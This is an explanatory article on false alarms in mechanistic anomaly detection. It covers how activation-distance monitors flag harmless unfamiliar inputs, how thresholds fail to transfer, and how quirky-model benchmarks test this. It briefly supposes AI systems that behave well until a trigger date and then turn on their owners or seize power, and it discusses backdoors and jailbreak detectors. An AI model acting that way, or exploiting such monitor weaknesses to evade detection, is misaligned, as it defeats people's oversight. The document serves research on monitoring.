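# False positives from harmless unfamiliar inputs in mechanistic anomaly detection

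## What the detector is asked to find, and what counts as a false positive

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem in AI safety research of noticing when a neural network has produced an output by an unusual internal process, even if the output itself looks fine. A neural network learns from examples, without anyone writing down the steps it follows, so an overseer learns little from a good answer about how the network reached it. A detector starts from a trusted set of inputs, on which people assume the network works in its normal way. It then has to sort later inputs by whether the network still works that way on them.

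In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained how mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary anomaly detection. A factory using ordinary anomaly detection can measure every widget and hold back any that lies several standard deviations from the average, without knowing in advance what a bad widget looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection also assumes that most cases are fine and the odd ones deserve a look, but the oddity has to lie in the reasoning behind the output. Erik Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, likewise distinguishes "unusual reasons for an output" from unusual inputs and unusual outputs. An unusual input is often much easier to spot than an unusual reason, so a detector built to find unusual reasons may respond mainly to unusual inputs.

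### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano gave the standard illustration in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally but that does not appear in its output.) He imagines a diamond in a vault, a collection of cameras, and a machine-learning model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour. Suppose the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. It may predict this because the diamond will be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture can be the same in every case, so nobody can tell the cases apart by looking at it.

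Normally, the image stays the same because the cameras keep catching light from an object whose atoms stay where they are. After a swap, it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way. Christiano suggests collecting situations in which nobody tampered, treating the reason the diamond appears in those as the normal reason, and checking whether that reason still applies in each new situation.

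He also states the task in general form. Let *f* be the network combined with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted picture shows a safe diamond, written as a number. On the trusted data, *f*(*x*) varies around its mean, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted data, and how much comes from some new reason. The answer does not depend on whether *x*\* looks strange. ARC points out that a network might behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier.

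### What the detector has to work with

Experiments need a more concrete version of the task. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, also 2024) gives it three parts: a network, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the network is assumed to behave normally, and a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of which the detector must classify as normal or anomalous. The detector's builder has the network and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have some untrusted inputs, but without labels for which are anomalous. With such labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning.

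Much of the difficulty with new inputs comes from the missing labels. A trusted set contains examples of normal processing, but it has no labels to separate regularities in the process from those specific to the examples. If every trusted sum uses small numbers, their size is as regular as the method of addition.

Many detectors try to infer the process from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while handling an input. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fed trusted prompts to a language model, recorded activations at various layers, fitted detectors to the distribution of those activations, and scored new prompts against it. Their working hypothesis is that anomalous examples make the network behave in ways that are statistical outliers relative to its normal behaviour. This approach uses "differs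 from the trusted examples" as a proxy for "came from a different process", but activations carry information about the input as well as about what the network does with it.

### Four cases

Whether an input resembles the trusted set is one question, and whether the network processes it normally is another. Xu has a simple example that separates them. Suppose a network learned to add during training, and it then receives two numbers bigger than any it has seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, he says, a detector should not flag it. Filling in the other combinations gives this table:

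| | Normal process | Changed process |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The network receives two small numbers, like those in the trusted set, and adds them. | The network receives two small numbers, like those in the trusted set, and returns a stored answer without adding. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The network receives two numbers larger than any in the trusted set and adds them with the same algorithm. | The network receives two numbers larger than any in the trusted set and switches to a faulty rule. |

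A detector that works as intended flags the right-hand column, while one that responds to unfamiliarity flags the bottom row. The second detector catches the faulty rule on large numbers only by luck, misses the stored answer, and raises an alarm over ordinary addition. Alarms of this last kind, on unfamiliar inputs that the network processes normally, are the troublesome false positives. Such an input is called an off-distribution normal input, and its harmless difference from the trusted set (larger numbers, harder questions, new names) is called benign novelty.

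A detector can also raise false alarms over familiar inputs, but there is an argument that these stay rare. Xu asks Filan to imagine a clean set of a million samples, new inputs from the same distribution, and a detector that flags everything that never occurred in the clean set. A harmless event much more common than one in a million would almost certainly have occurred there already, so false alarms should come at a rate of about one in a million, and more data lowers the rate further. This is a little optimistic, since many harmless events that are each too rare to have appeared in the clean set could be common taken together. More data still helps, except when the distribution itself changes. A clean set that ends in 2023 contains no examples from 2024, however large it is. ARC makes a similar distinction, calling the false positives that can arise on in-distribution inputs quantitatively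 mild and those that come with distributional shift much more severe.

### Why people disagree about what is anomalous

Using the table requires being able to tell whether a process has changed, but there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Jenner says that finding such a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now, researchers rely on intuition, and he hopes that a shared collection of example problems will partly make up for the lack of a definition.

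Intuition is enough for addition, but other cases quickly become difficult. Xu and Filan discuss an AI system that checks the date, behaves well until day 50, and then turns on its owners. Training stops at day 40, so the check gives the same result throughout training. Xu proposes treating that constant result as part of the normal mechanism and flagging the system when the result changes. Now suppose a harmless system was trained only on data from before 2024. When it first receives a date in 2024, something that was constant in training also changes. A rule that flags any such change would catch the treacherous system but also flag the harmless one, and Xu grants that the rule may flag too much.

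One could describe the process more abstractly. Xu imagines an AI journalist that encounters a coup for the first time. It is doing the same thing as before if it still writes down what its cameras show, but not if it starts making things up. Filan objects that many new problems call for thought that is the same only at a very high level. A person learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, which resembles their reasoning the day before only when described very abstractly. At that level of abstraction, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing as before on the day it seizes it. So a fine-grained description makes every novelty count as a new process, while a coarse one fails to distinguish the betrayal from normal behavior. Xu called the objection extremely valid, and I don't think anything in his reply settles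 which level of description is right.

A new input may also trigger a process that is new but harmless. In ARC's vault example, nobody attempts a robbery anywhere in the training data, then a robber arrives and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe and the cameras show it accurately, but a successful defence never explained the diamond's safety in training. The detector may therefore flag the defence just as it would flag tampering, in which case, as ARC puts it, the method works "too well". In Filan's version, the devil turns up and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu conceded that this is probably a different mechanism from building walls against robbers. He proposed requiring only that the diamond appear on camera for the usual reason, whatever the reason it remains in the vault.

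Other researchers define anomalies more broadly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the detector's job as telling normal mechanisms, which are consistent with the trusted set, from anomalous mechanisms, which are absent from it. By that definition, the clever defence is an anomaly. The paper also presents the detection of out-of-distribution images as preliminary evidence that its method generalises. Someone who thinks a network can process an odd image in its usual way would count some of those detections as errors. Two papers can therefore both report success at "mechanistic anomaly detection" while using different standards for which flags are correct.

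### Wrong about the process, or wrong about harm

Some of this disagreement goes away if we distinguish two kinds of false positive. A flag is a false positive about the process if the network was working normally, and a false positive about harm if nothing bad was going on, whether or not the process had changed. Flagging the addition of large numbers is a false positive of both kinds. Flagging the clever defence is a false positive only about harm, because something new had happened in the network.

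Better measurement of the process could in principle eliminate the false alarm over addition, but not the one over the clever defence, because even a perfect detector of changed processes would raise it. Someone has to review that case, or else narrow the question as Xu does. From here on, "false positive" means one about the process unless otherwise specified.

To count such errors, an experimenter needs to know which process the network used. Johnston and colleagues arranged this by training models to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that score above the threshold. Researchers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold.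 It is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose two anomalous inputs score 9 and 5, and two normal inputs score 7 and 2. The anomalous input scores higher in three of the four pairs of one anomalous and one normal input, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 6, the detector flags one of the two normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 50%. Both figures depend on which normal inputs the experimenter put in the test. If all of them resemble the trusted set, neither figure measures how the detector handles harmless unfamiliar inputs.

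### How many false alarms are too many

Jenner hopes that every bad case will involve unusual reasons, and he accepts that many unusual cases will be fine. He thinks a detector can often flag some harmless cases along with the bad ones, as long as it isn't excessive. ARC likewise thinks that for some purposes, such as guarding against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, it may be acceptable to flag every out-of-distribution situation and have someone oversee it. That isn't acceptable for the vault, where the purpose is to judge new situations correctly.

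The harm from a false positive depends on the response to the flag. Discarding one output and asking again disrupts little. Taking the system offline to retrain it, the response Xu has in mind, is much more disruptive, and ARC notes that in some high-stakes settings even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. Most inputs to a deployed system also differ at least somewhat from its training data, so a method that flags a large share of them has not solved the problem.

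Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests a day, of which ten are anomalous and 10,000 are unfamiliar but normal. A detector catches all ten anomalies, never flags a familiar request, and flags half of the unfamiliar normal ones. Its false-positive rate is about 5%, and its AUROC is at least 0.95, because every anomaly scores higher than at least 95% of the normal requests. Both figures look good, but reviewers would have to go through 5,000 harmless, unfamiliar requests a day to find the ten anomalies.

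## How a distance score turns unfamiliar inputs into alarms

Detectors of this kind usually score an input by how far its activations lie from those of the trusted set. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses distance from the trusted average in units of the trusted set's spread in each direction. A person three centimetres taller than average is unremarkable because adult heights vary a lot, but a bolt one millimetre longer than average may be a serious outlier because bolts in one batch hardly vary. Similarly, a small shift in activations gets a high score if it lies in a direction where the trusted set hardly varies, which causes much of the trouble with harmless new inputs.

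### Building the detector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trusted inputs through the network and record the activations at one layer. Each input gives a list of *d* numbers, written as a vector *x*.
2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies across the trusted inputs and how the numbers vary together.
3. For each new input, compute the squared distance *D*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).
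4. Choose a threshold that only a small share of trusted inputs exceed, and flag any new input that scores above it.

If *d* is 1, the formula in step 3 gives the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. Johnston and colleagues needed only the first three steps because they reported AUROC, but running such a detector on live traffic also requires the fourth.

The vector *x* can contain probe outputs instead of raw activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts an answer from the activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a probe at every layer, concatenated the outputs into one vector per question, and applied the same formula to that vector.

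Step 2 needs a surprisingly large amount of data. Suppose the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in 500 dimensions, and the fit uses 1,000 trusted inputs. Those inputs will have an average squared distance of about 500, but fresh inputs from the same distribution will average about 1,000, because the fit also captures random variation in the first sample. A threshold based on the fitted inputs would therefore flag practically everything. Setting the threshold on trusted inputs held out from the fit easily avoids this problem, but even a perfect fit would still produce false alarms on unfamiliar inputs.

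### What raises the score

Take a new population of inputs whose activations have mean μ + δ and covariance Σ′. Here δ is the shift, the difference between the new average and the trusted one. Each new vector differs from μ by δ plus some random variation ε that averages to zero. Putting δ + ε into the formula gives three terms. The term that mixes δ with ε averages to zero, which leaves

E[*D*²] = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ′).

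The first term is the squared size of the shift, measured relative to the spread of the trusted inputs. The second term measures how widely the new inputs scatter compared with the trusted ones, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the trusted population, δ is zero and Σ′ equals Σ, so the expected squared distance is *d*.

This expression does not depend on why the activations moved. Harder questions and a faulty rule can both produce δ, and if they produce the same δ and the same scatter, the average score is the same.

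The second term can cause false alarms even when the average does not shift. Suppose there are two dimensions, and the new questions differ from the trusted ones only in being more varied, with the same average but twice the standard deviation in every direction. Their average squared distance is 8 instead of 2, and a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted questions flags 47% of the new ones.

Keenan and colleagues point out that activation-based detectors assume anomalous mechanisms leave detectable patterns in the activations. A user who treats a high score as evidence of a changed process is assuming the converse, that such patterns come from anomalous mechanisms, which doesn't follow.

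A benign shift and a process shift can also interact. Write δ = *b* + *c*, where *b* comes from the unfamiliar input and *c* from the changed process. The first term then becomes

*b*ᵀΣ⁻¹*b* + *c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c* + 2*b*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*.

The last part can be negative. If harder questions push the activations five standard deviations along some direction, and a faulty rule pushes them three back, the faulty answers end up closer to the trusted average than the correct ones, so a higher score is evidence that the network answered normally.

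### Why a narrow trusted set makes things worse

Any covariance matrix has principal components, perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. Let *y*ᵢ be how far an input lies from the mean along component *i*, and λᵢ the variance of the trusted set along it. Then

*D*² = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ²/λᵢ,

where Σᵢ means "add up over all components". Each squared deviation gets divided by the trusted variance in its own direction, so a small λᵢ makes for a very sensitive detector in that direction. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) describes the same property from the other side: directions of high variation count for less in judging how far an observation has departed from the centre. This is useful when the trusted set already contains the harmless variation that one wants to ignore. When it doesn't, the harmless variation falls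 in exactly the directions where the detector is most sensitive.

Suppose some direction in a network's activations tracks the size of the numbers the network is adding. In a trusted set of one-digit sums, activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along this direction. Three-digit sums move them by 0.5, or five standard deviations, which adds 25 to the squared distance. Now suppose that a switch to a faulty rule moves the activations by 3 along another direction, where the trusted standard deviation is 2. This shift is six times as large, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations, so it adds just 2.25 to the squared distance.

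If the trusted set had included some three-digit sums, λ would have been larger in the first direction and the detector would not have flagged those sums. But people often can't get trusted examples of the hard cases. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to easy questions because those may be the only ones on which anyone can check that the model told the truth.

The directions that dominate the score may also contribute little to the network's answer. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) examined an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and dogs. They split its 512-dimensional final features into the nine components with the most variance and the 503 with the least. A simple classifier using only the top nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as one using all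 512, while one using only the other 503 reached 20.5%.

The pattern reversed for detecting foreign images. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how well the distance separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.94 with only the 503 low-variance components, as good as with the full distance, and 0.88 with only the top nine. So the detector worked best with directions that contained very little information about the image's class.

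The score's sensitivity to low-variance directions is fine for catching house numbers, but it's a bit worrying if you want to know whether the network classified a picture in its usual way, because something can change the score a lot without affecting what mostly determines the answer. However, this evidence comes from one classifier and one kind of foreign image, and a faulty process might also leave traces in the low-variance directions.

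Small shifts also add up across dimensions. Suppose a harmless change moves the average by half a standard deviation in each of 500 dimensions, too little to stand out in any one of them. Together the shifts add 500 × 0.25 = 125 to the expected squared distance, which is 500 for trusted inputs. For Gaussian data, the threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs is about 553, and about 97% of the new inputs exceed it. A harmless change in style or topic that slightly shifts many directions at once could therefore set off the alarm almost every time.

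### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, suppose a network's activations have only two dimensions, and in the trusted set they average zero on both axes, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The squared distance is then the sum of the two squared coordinates. Harder questions shift the activations by 5 on the first axis, and a changed process shifts them by 3 on the second, with the noise unchanged in both cases. The threshold on squared distance is 5.99, which 5% of trusted inputs exceed.

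| Inputs | Center of the activations | Average squared distance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy normal (like the trusted set) | (0, 0) | 2 | 5% |
| Easy anomalous | (0, 3) | 11 | 77% |
| Hard normal | (5, 0) | 27 | over 99% |
| Hard anomalous | (5, 3) | 36 | over 99% |

The detector does well on easy questions. It catches about three quarters of the anomalies and separates easy anomalous inputs from easy normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Someone who tested it only on familiar inputs would probably conclude that it works well.

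On hard questions, the detector flags nearly every input, normal or anomalous, so at this threshold a reviewer learns almost nothing from an alarm except that the question is hard. The AUROC for hard anomalous against hard normal inputs is 0.72, which beats chance because the process shift still adds 9 to the average squared distance. But noise changes the squared distance much more when an input is already far from the center than when it is near, so it mostly obscures the 9-point increase.

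Comparing easy anomalous inputs with hard normal ones gives the worst result. The easy anomalies score higher in only about 8% of pairs, an AUROC of 0.08. Reviewers who work down from the highest score will read many correct answers to hard questions before they reach the faulty answers to easy ones.

Raising the threshold from 5.99 to about 45 brings the false-positive rate on hard normal inputs down to 5%, but the detector then catches only about a fifth of the hard anomalies and essentially none of the easy ones. No choice of threshold fixes this, because the score adds two kinds of shift together and the threshold is applied only to the total.

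The activations still contain the information needed to tell hard anomalous inputs from hard normal ones. A score that used only the second axis would separate them with an AUROC of 0.97, and difficulty would not affect the score. But choosing that axis requires knowing which one reflects the process, and the trusted set doesn't show this. Both axes have the same mean and variance there, and swapping the labels "difficulty" and "process" would leave every trusted input looking the same.

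The example is deliberately simple, with the two shifts at right angles and the noise unchanged. In a real network, both shifts would probably spread over many directions and partly overlap. The sizes 5 and 3 are also made up. The detector would do much better if the benign shift were 1 instead of 5, so experiments are needed to measure how much benign novelty worsens detection.

### Other ways of measuring distance

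The Mahalanobis distance may itself contribute to false alarms because it describes the whole trusted set by a single mean and covariance, which fit badly if the activations form several clumps or a curved band. The local outlier factor avoids this by finding the trusted examples nearest to a new input and comparing how crowded the input's surroundings are with how crowded theirs are. If the new input lies about 5 units from its nearest trusted neighbors, and they lie about half a unit from their own neighbors, its score is roughly 10.

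The local outlier factor works better than the Mahalanobis distance on a trusted set that forms separate clusters, and it can give a high score to an input in a gap between clusters, where the Mahalanobis distance may be small. But a hard question far from every easy one still has no close neighbors, so it gets a high score whether or not the network answered it properly.

Another score uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features seem to match something recognizable, such as a topic or a style of writing. For each test input, Johnston and colleagues counted the active features that no trusted input had activated. The reasoning is the same as for a distance score, although the count is not a geometric distance. If the trusted set never mentions volcanoes, a harmless question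 about volcanoes is likely to activate features that no trusted input did.

Johnston and colleagues compared these scores with the Mahalanobis distance across datasets and layers, and found that performance was closely correlated (*r* = 0.97 for the local outlier factor and *r* = 0.99 for the count of new features). They concluded that most detectors that ultimately depend on activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations are between detectors' overall performance on each task, so they don't prove that the detectors raise false alarms on the same inputs. But they do suggest that a more sophisticated measure of distance from the same trusted examples won't change much.

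### Why the threshold doesn't carry over

Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so it is better to set the threshold from the scores of normal inputs held out of the fit than to take a value like 5.99 from a formula. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read the activations of language-model agents, calculates how many held-out inputs this takes. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of normal cases will trigger the alarm, one needs at least 59 independent normal cases, with the threshold set at the highest score among them.

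The threshold is too low only if the highest of the 59 scores, and therefore every score, falls below the true 95th percentile. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%, which is why 59 scores are used.

The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the 59. With a million easy questions, one could set the false-positive rate on easy questions very precisely but would still have no guarantee for hard ones. Mallen and colleagues say in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has seen only easy truthful examples but should also accept hard ones.

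*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate across different kinds of benign traffic. The paper studies detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers often calibrate these detectors on curated sets of harmless instructions, which can differ a lot from what real users type.

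Sometimes the score still separates anomalous from normal inputs, and only the threshold is wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger in the input. Its score is an acceptance rate, which measures how often a language model agrees with text proposed by a helper model. On clean inputs, the average rate was about 0.83 for school mathematics problems and 0.68 for news summaries, because a summary can continue in many more reasonable ways than a calculation can. A threshold that suits mathematics could therefore flag many ordinary summaries. But triggered inputs had a far lower average rate than clean ones in all four domains tested, and even for summaries, the hardest case, the AUROC was 0.874. A separate threshold for each domain would solve much of the problem here. It wouldn't in the two-dimensional example, because the score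 itself has become poor at separating hard anomalous inputs from hard normal ones.

A threshold set on one kind of input can fail on another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks and set the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on harmless coding requests, both as short prompts and with whole code repositories added, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.12% on the short requests to 82.14% on the long ones. Most of the rise is probably because this probe builds its score from the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt, and a long prompt offers many more chances of a high score.

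Other designs produced far fewer false positives. The false positive rate of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments rose from 0.7% to only 1.23%. Another design had no false positives on the long prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks, so a harmless change in the inputs can make a detector miss attacks as well as raise false alarms.

These were supervised probes, trained on labelled examples of attacks, so they could learn to ignore differences that don't help separate attacks from harmless requests. A Mahalanobis detector has no examples of anomalies to learn from and adds up deviations in every direction. That probably makes it more likely to raise false alarms over harmless changes, although the two kinds of detector do different jobs and these results don't compare them directly.

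### What the false alarms cost

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how the detector treats unfamiliar inputs. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, 10 of them anomalous, and the detector catches 9 of those 10. A fifth of the normal outputs come from unfamiliar inputs. The false-positive rate is 1% on familiar inputs and 60% on unfamiliar ones.

| | Number | Alarms |
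|---|---|---|
| Anomalous outputs | 10 | 9 |
| Normal outputs, familiar inputs | 7,992 | about 80 |
| Normal outputs, unfamiliar inputs | 1,998 | about 1,199 |

When the detector responds to novelty, only 9 of about 1,288 alarms are real, or 0.7%, so a reviewer would go through about 143 alarms for each real anomaly. If the false-positive rate were 1% on unfamiliar inputs too, there would be about 109 alarms, 8% of them real, and the reviewer would go through about 12 for each real anomaly.

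The number of alarms also depends on who is using the system. If the unfamiliar share of normal outputs doubles from a fifth to two fifths, perhaps because the product has launched in a new country, false alarms nearly double, to about 2,460, even though the number of anomalies hasn't changed. Someone watching for signs of trouble couldn't tell from the alarm count alone that the increase was harmless.

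When almost all alarms are false, reviewers also develop alarm fatigue. They start to dismiss alarms quickly or stop looking at them, and may miss a real one. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argue that anomaly detectors need a high detection rate for true hazards and, to avoid alarm fatigue, a low false alarm rate. The 90% in the calculation is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. After a hundred false alarms, a tired reviewer may recognize a much smaller share.

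Developers who run activation-based monitors on real traffic aim to flag much less than 1% of inputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a system that looks for attempts to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a Claude model. They calibrated many of their experimental classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial on production traffic that began in December 2025, the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. An earlier system had refused 0.38%, which, together with the computation it required, made it less practical to deploy.

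Kramár and colleagues apply the same priority when they choose a threshold. They minimize a quantity that weights the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Harmless security questions that resemble attacks get much less weight, because occasional false alarms on them are acceptable. Dividing harmless inputs this way makes sense if one knows in advance which kinds are likely to cause trouble, but benign novelty consists of inputs that nobody thought to collect.

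In the invented stream of 10,000 outputs, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean about five false alarms alongside the nine real ones. If a fifth of normal outputs come from unfamiliar inputs, the detector could flag at most 0.25% of those outputs and stay at that rate, even if it flagged none from familiar inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the hard normal inputs set off the alarm more than 99% of the time.

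A detector that raises many false alarms can still be useful if something more accurate checks them. In Anthropic's trial, a probe on the model's activations that took little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier. The probe would have raised far too many false alarms to refuse requests on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest research on sorting anomalies into negligible nuisances and potential hazards.

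But Anthropic could train a classifier for its second stage because it knew what it was looking for and had examples. A mechanistic anomaly detector has no labelled anomalies to train on, so its second stage has to be a person or a method that examines how the network produced the output. Another measure of distance from the same trusted set would probably flag the same hard questions.

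## How quirky-model tests include unfamiliar normal inputs

Measuring false alarms on harmless unfamiliar inputs requires unfamiliar inputs that the network is known to process normally. Quirky models supply such inputs. They are trained to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others, so experimenters know from the name in the prompt which process to expect. In the original version, by Mallen and colleagues, the model answers correctly for Alice and uses the faulty rule for Bob.

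Mallen and colleagues made 12 sets of two-choice questions, each set with its own faulty rule. In the addition set, the model judges statements such as "3 + 214 = 217". Alice accepts the true sum, while Bob follows the faulty rule and accepts the sum with one added to its first digit, here 317. Other faulty rules are more like mistakes a careless person might make. For example, Bob judges whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants by whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries. They trained eight language models on each set separately, which gave them 96 quirky models.

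Bob's rule often gives the right answer by accident. Given "3 + 214 = 219", both characters answer "false", Alice because the sum is wrong and Bob because his rule gives 317. A detector that only flags wrong answers would miss this case, because Bob's answer is right and only his process differs from Alice's. Johnston and colleagues report separate results for questions where the characters agree and where they disagree.

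### Hard Alice questions as the control

Each set of questions has a measure of difficulty, such as how large the smaller number in a sum is or how few people live in a city. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. They fitted the detector on Alice's easy questions, then tested how well its scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

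Alice's hard questions are the control for novelty. They differ from the trusted set in difficulty, just as Bob's do, but the model should still be answering them by its normal process. If the experimenters had compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones instead, a detector that measured only difficulty would have looked excellent. In the two-dimensional example above, a score that used only the difficulty axis would separate hard anomalous inputs from easy normal ones with an AUROC of over 0.99, but its AUROC against hard normal inputs would be exactly 0.5.

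The severity of this test depends on how much the hard questions move the activations. In a progress update on the benchmark, EleutherAI, the research group behind both quirky-model papers, plotted activations along their main directions of variation. For questions about city populations, the activations in a middle layer closely resembled the two-dimensional example. The first direction separated anomalous from normal questions, and the second separated the trusted questions from the hard normal ones. The group suggests that the second direction may track the logarithm of the city's population.

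Plots of the same layer showed no visible separation between trusted and test questions about whether a product review is positive. The plots could have missed a shift in low-variance directions, to which the Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive. But if there was little shift, doing well on these reviews would not show that a detector tolerates unfamiliar inputs.

In two other sets, hard normal questions are unfamiliar in their answers as well as their difficulty. Johnston and colleagues found that over 99% of the easy questions in SciQ, a set of science questions, had "true" as the correct answer, while over 99% of the hard ones had "false". The population questions had a similar reversal. Bob's faulty rule may sometimes give the answer that was usual in the trusted set, which could make his questions look less anomalous than Alice's. Johnston and colleagues kept both sets to test how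 detectors perform under a shift, but they describe this shift as extreme and unintended.

The models may also not process Alice's hard questions in the normal way. Johnston and colleagues tested the models by giving them the same question with an Alice prompt and with a Bob prompt, then measuring how closely the answers matched each character's labels. This shows whether changing the name changes the answer, but not whether the model uses the same method for Alice's large sums as for her small ones. A model might recall small sums and calculate large ones. Flagging a large sum would then detect a real but harmless change in process, and the benchmark would still count the flag as a false positive.

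### How the names gave the answer away

The original test matched normal and anomalous prompts for difficulty but not for names. Every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contained "Alice", while every anomalous prompt contained a name absent from the trusted prompts. EleutherAI pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying which name was present. None of the detectors searched the text for names, but Johnston and colleagues say that probes on the activations could pick up the same signal.

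So a detector in this test could still confuse an unfamiliar input with a changed process, because of the name rather than the difficulty. A detector that reacted to any new name would flag Bob, but it would also flag Carol if the model had learned to answer her questions correctly. EleutherAI expects realistic triggers of anomalous behavior to be much subtler than a single word.

The repair used 16 "Alice-like" names, which call for correct answers, and 16 "Bob-like" names, which call for the faulty rule. The models learned all 32 names during training, on both easy and hard questions. The trusted set contains only the first four Alice-like names, with questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty. The test set contains the last twelve names of each kind, with questions above the 75th percentile. Every test prompt now has a name that is new to the detector, so the detector can't separate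 the two groups by whether a name is new.

The task became harder on most of the question sets, which Johnston and colleagues say supports their suspicion that the original detectors were using the names. That is plausible, but the repair also made the normal test questions less familiar, since they no longer share a name with the trusted set. That change alone could lower a detector's score.

The repair also can't remove every trace of the names. The model has to identify the kind of name in its input to choose a rule, so its activations probably carry some trace of a Bob-like name. A detector that responds to this trace is responding to something that helps select the process, which is closer to the goal than recognizing the word "Alice".

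### One sum in the repaired test

For example, the true statement "4,812 + 3,975 = 8,787" counts as hard because the smaller of the two numbers being added is large. It therefore can't be in the trusted set, but it could appear in the test set with either kind of name. The table compares it with an easy sum and with a false version of the same hard sum.

| Statement | Name in the prompt | Set | Model's expected answer | Correct response from the detector |
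|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 214 = 217 | One of the first four Alice-like names | Trusted | True | None (used to fit the detector) |
| 4,812 + 3,975 = 8,787 | One of the last twelve Alice-like names | Test | True | No alarm |
| 4,812 + 3,975 = 8,787 | One of the last twelve Bob-like names | Test | False, because Bob's rule gives 9,787 | Alarm |
| 4,812 + 3,975 = 8,737 | One of the last twelve Bob-like names | Test | False, which happens to be correct | Alarm |

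The second row is an off-distribution normal input. It has an unseen name and larger numbers than the trusted sums, but neither is a reason for an alarm. The last row requires an alarm even though the answer is right.

Questions between the 25th and 75th percentiles of difficulty appear in neither set, which leaves a wide gap between the fitting and test questions. This gap makes the test demanding, but the test can't measure how a detector's behavior changes as questions gradually get harder, which may be closer to ordinary use.

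### What the AUROC leaves out

Because both test groups are hard, the AUROC depends only on how their scores compare with each other, not on how either group compares with the trusted set. Suppose trusted questions score between 0 and 10, Alice's hard questions between 40 and 50, and Bob's between 60 and 70. Every Bob question scores higher than every Alice question, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But a threshold of 10, chosen because no trusted question exceeds it, would flag every hard question from Alice, a false-positive rate of 100%.

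A threshold of 55 would separate the two groups perfectly. Choosing it requires some idea of the scores that hard normal questions get, and the trusted set contains no hard questions.

A poor AUROC doesn't imply many false alarms on unfamiliar inputs, either. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and be useless for finding Bob. But with a threshold that 5% of trusted questions exceed, it would flag only about 5% of Alice's hard questions.

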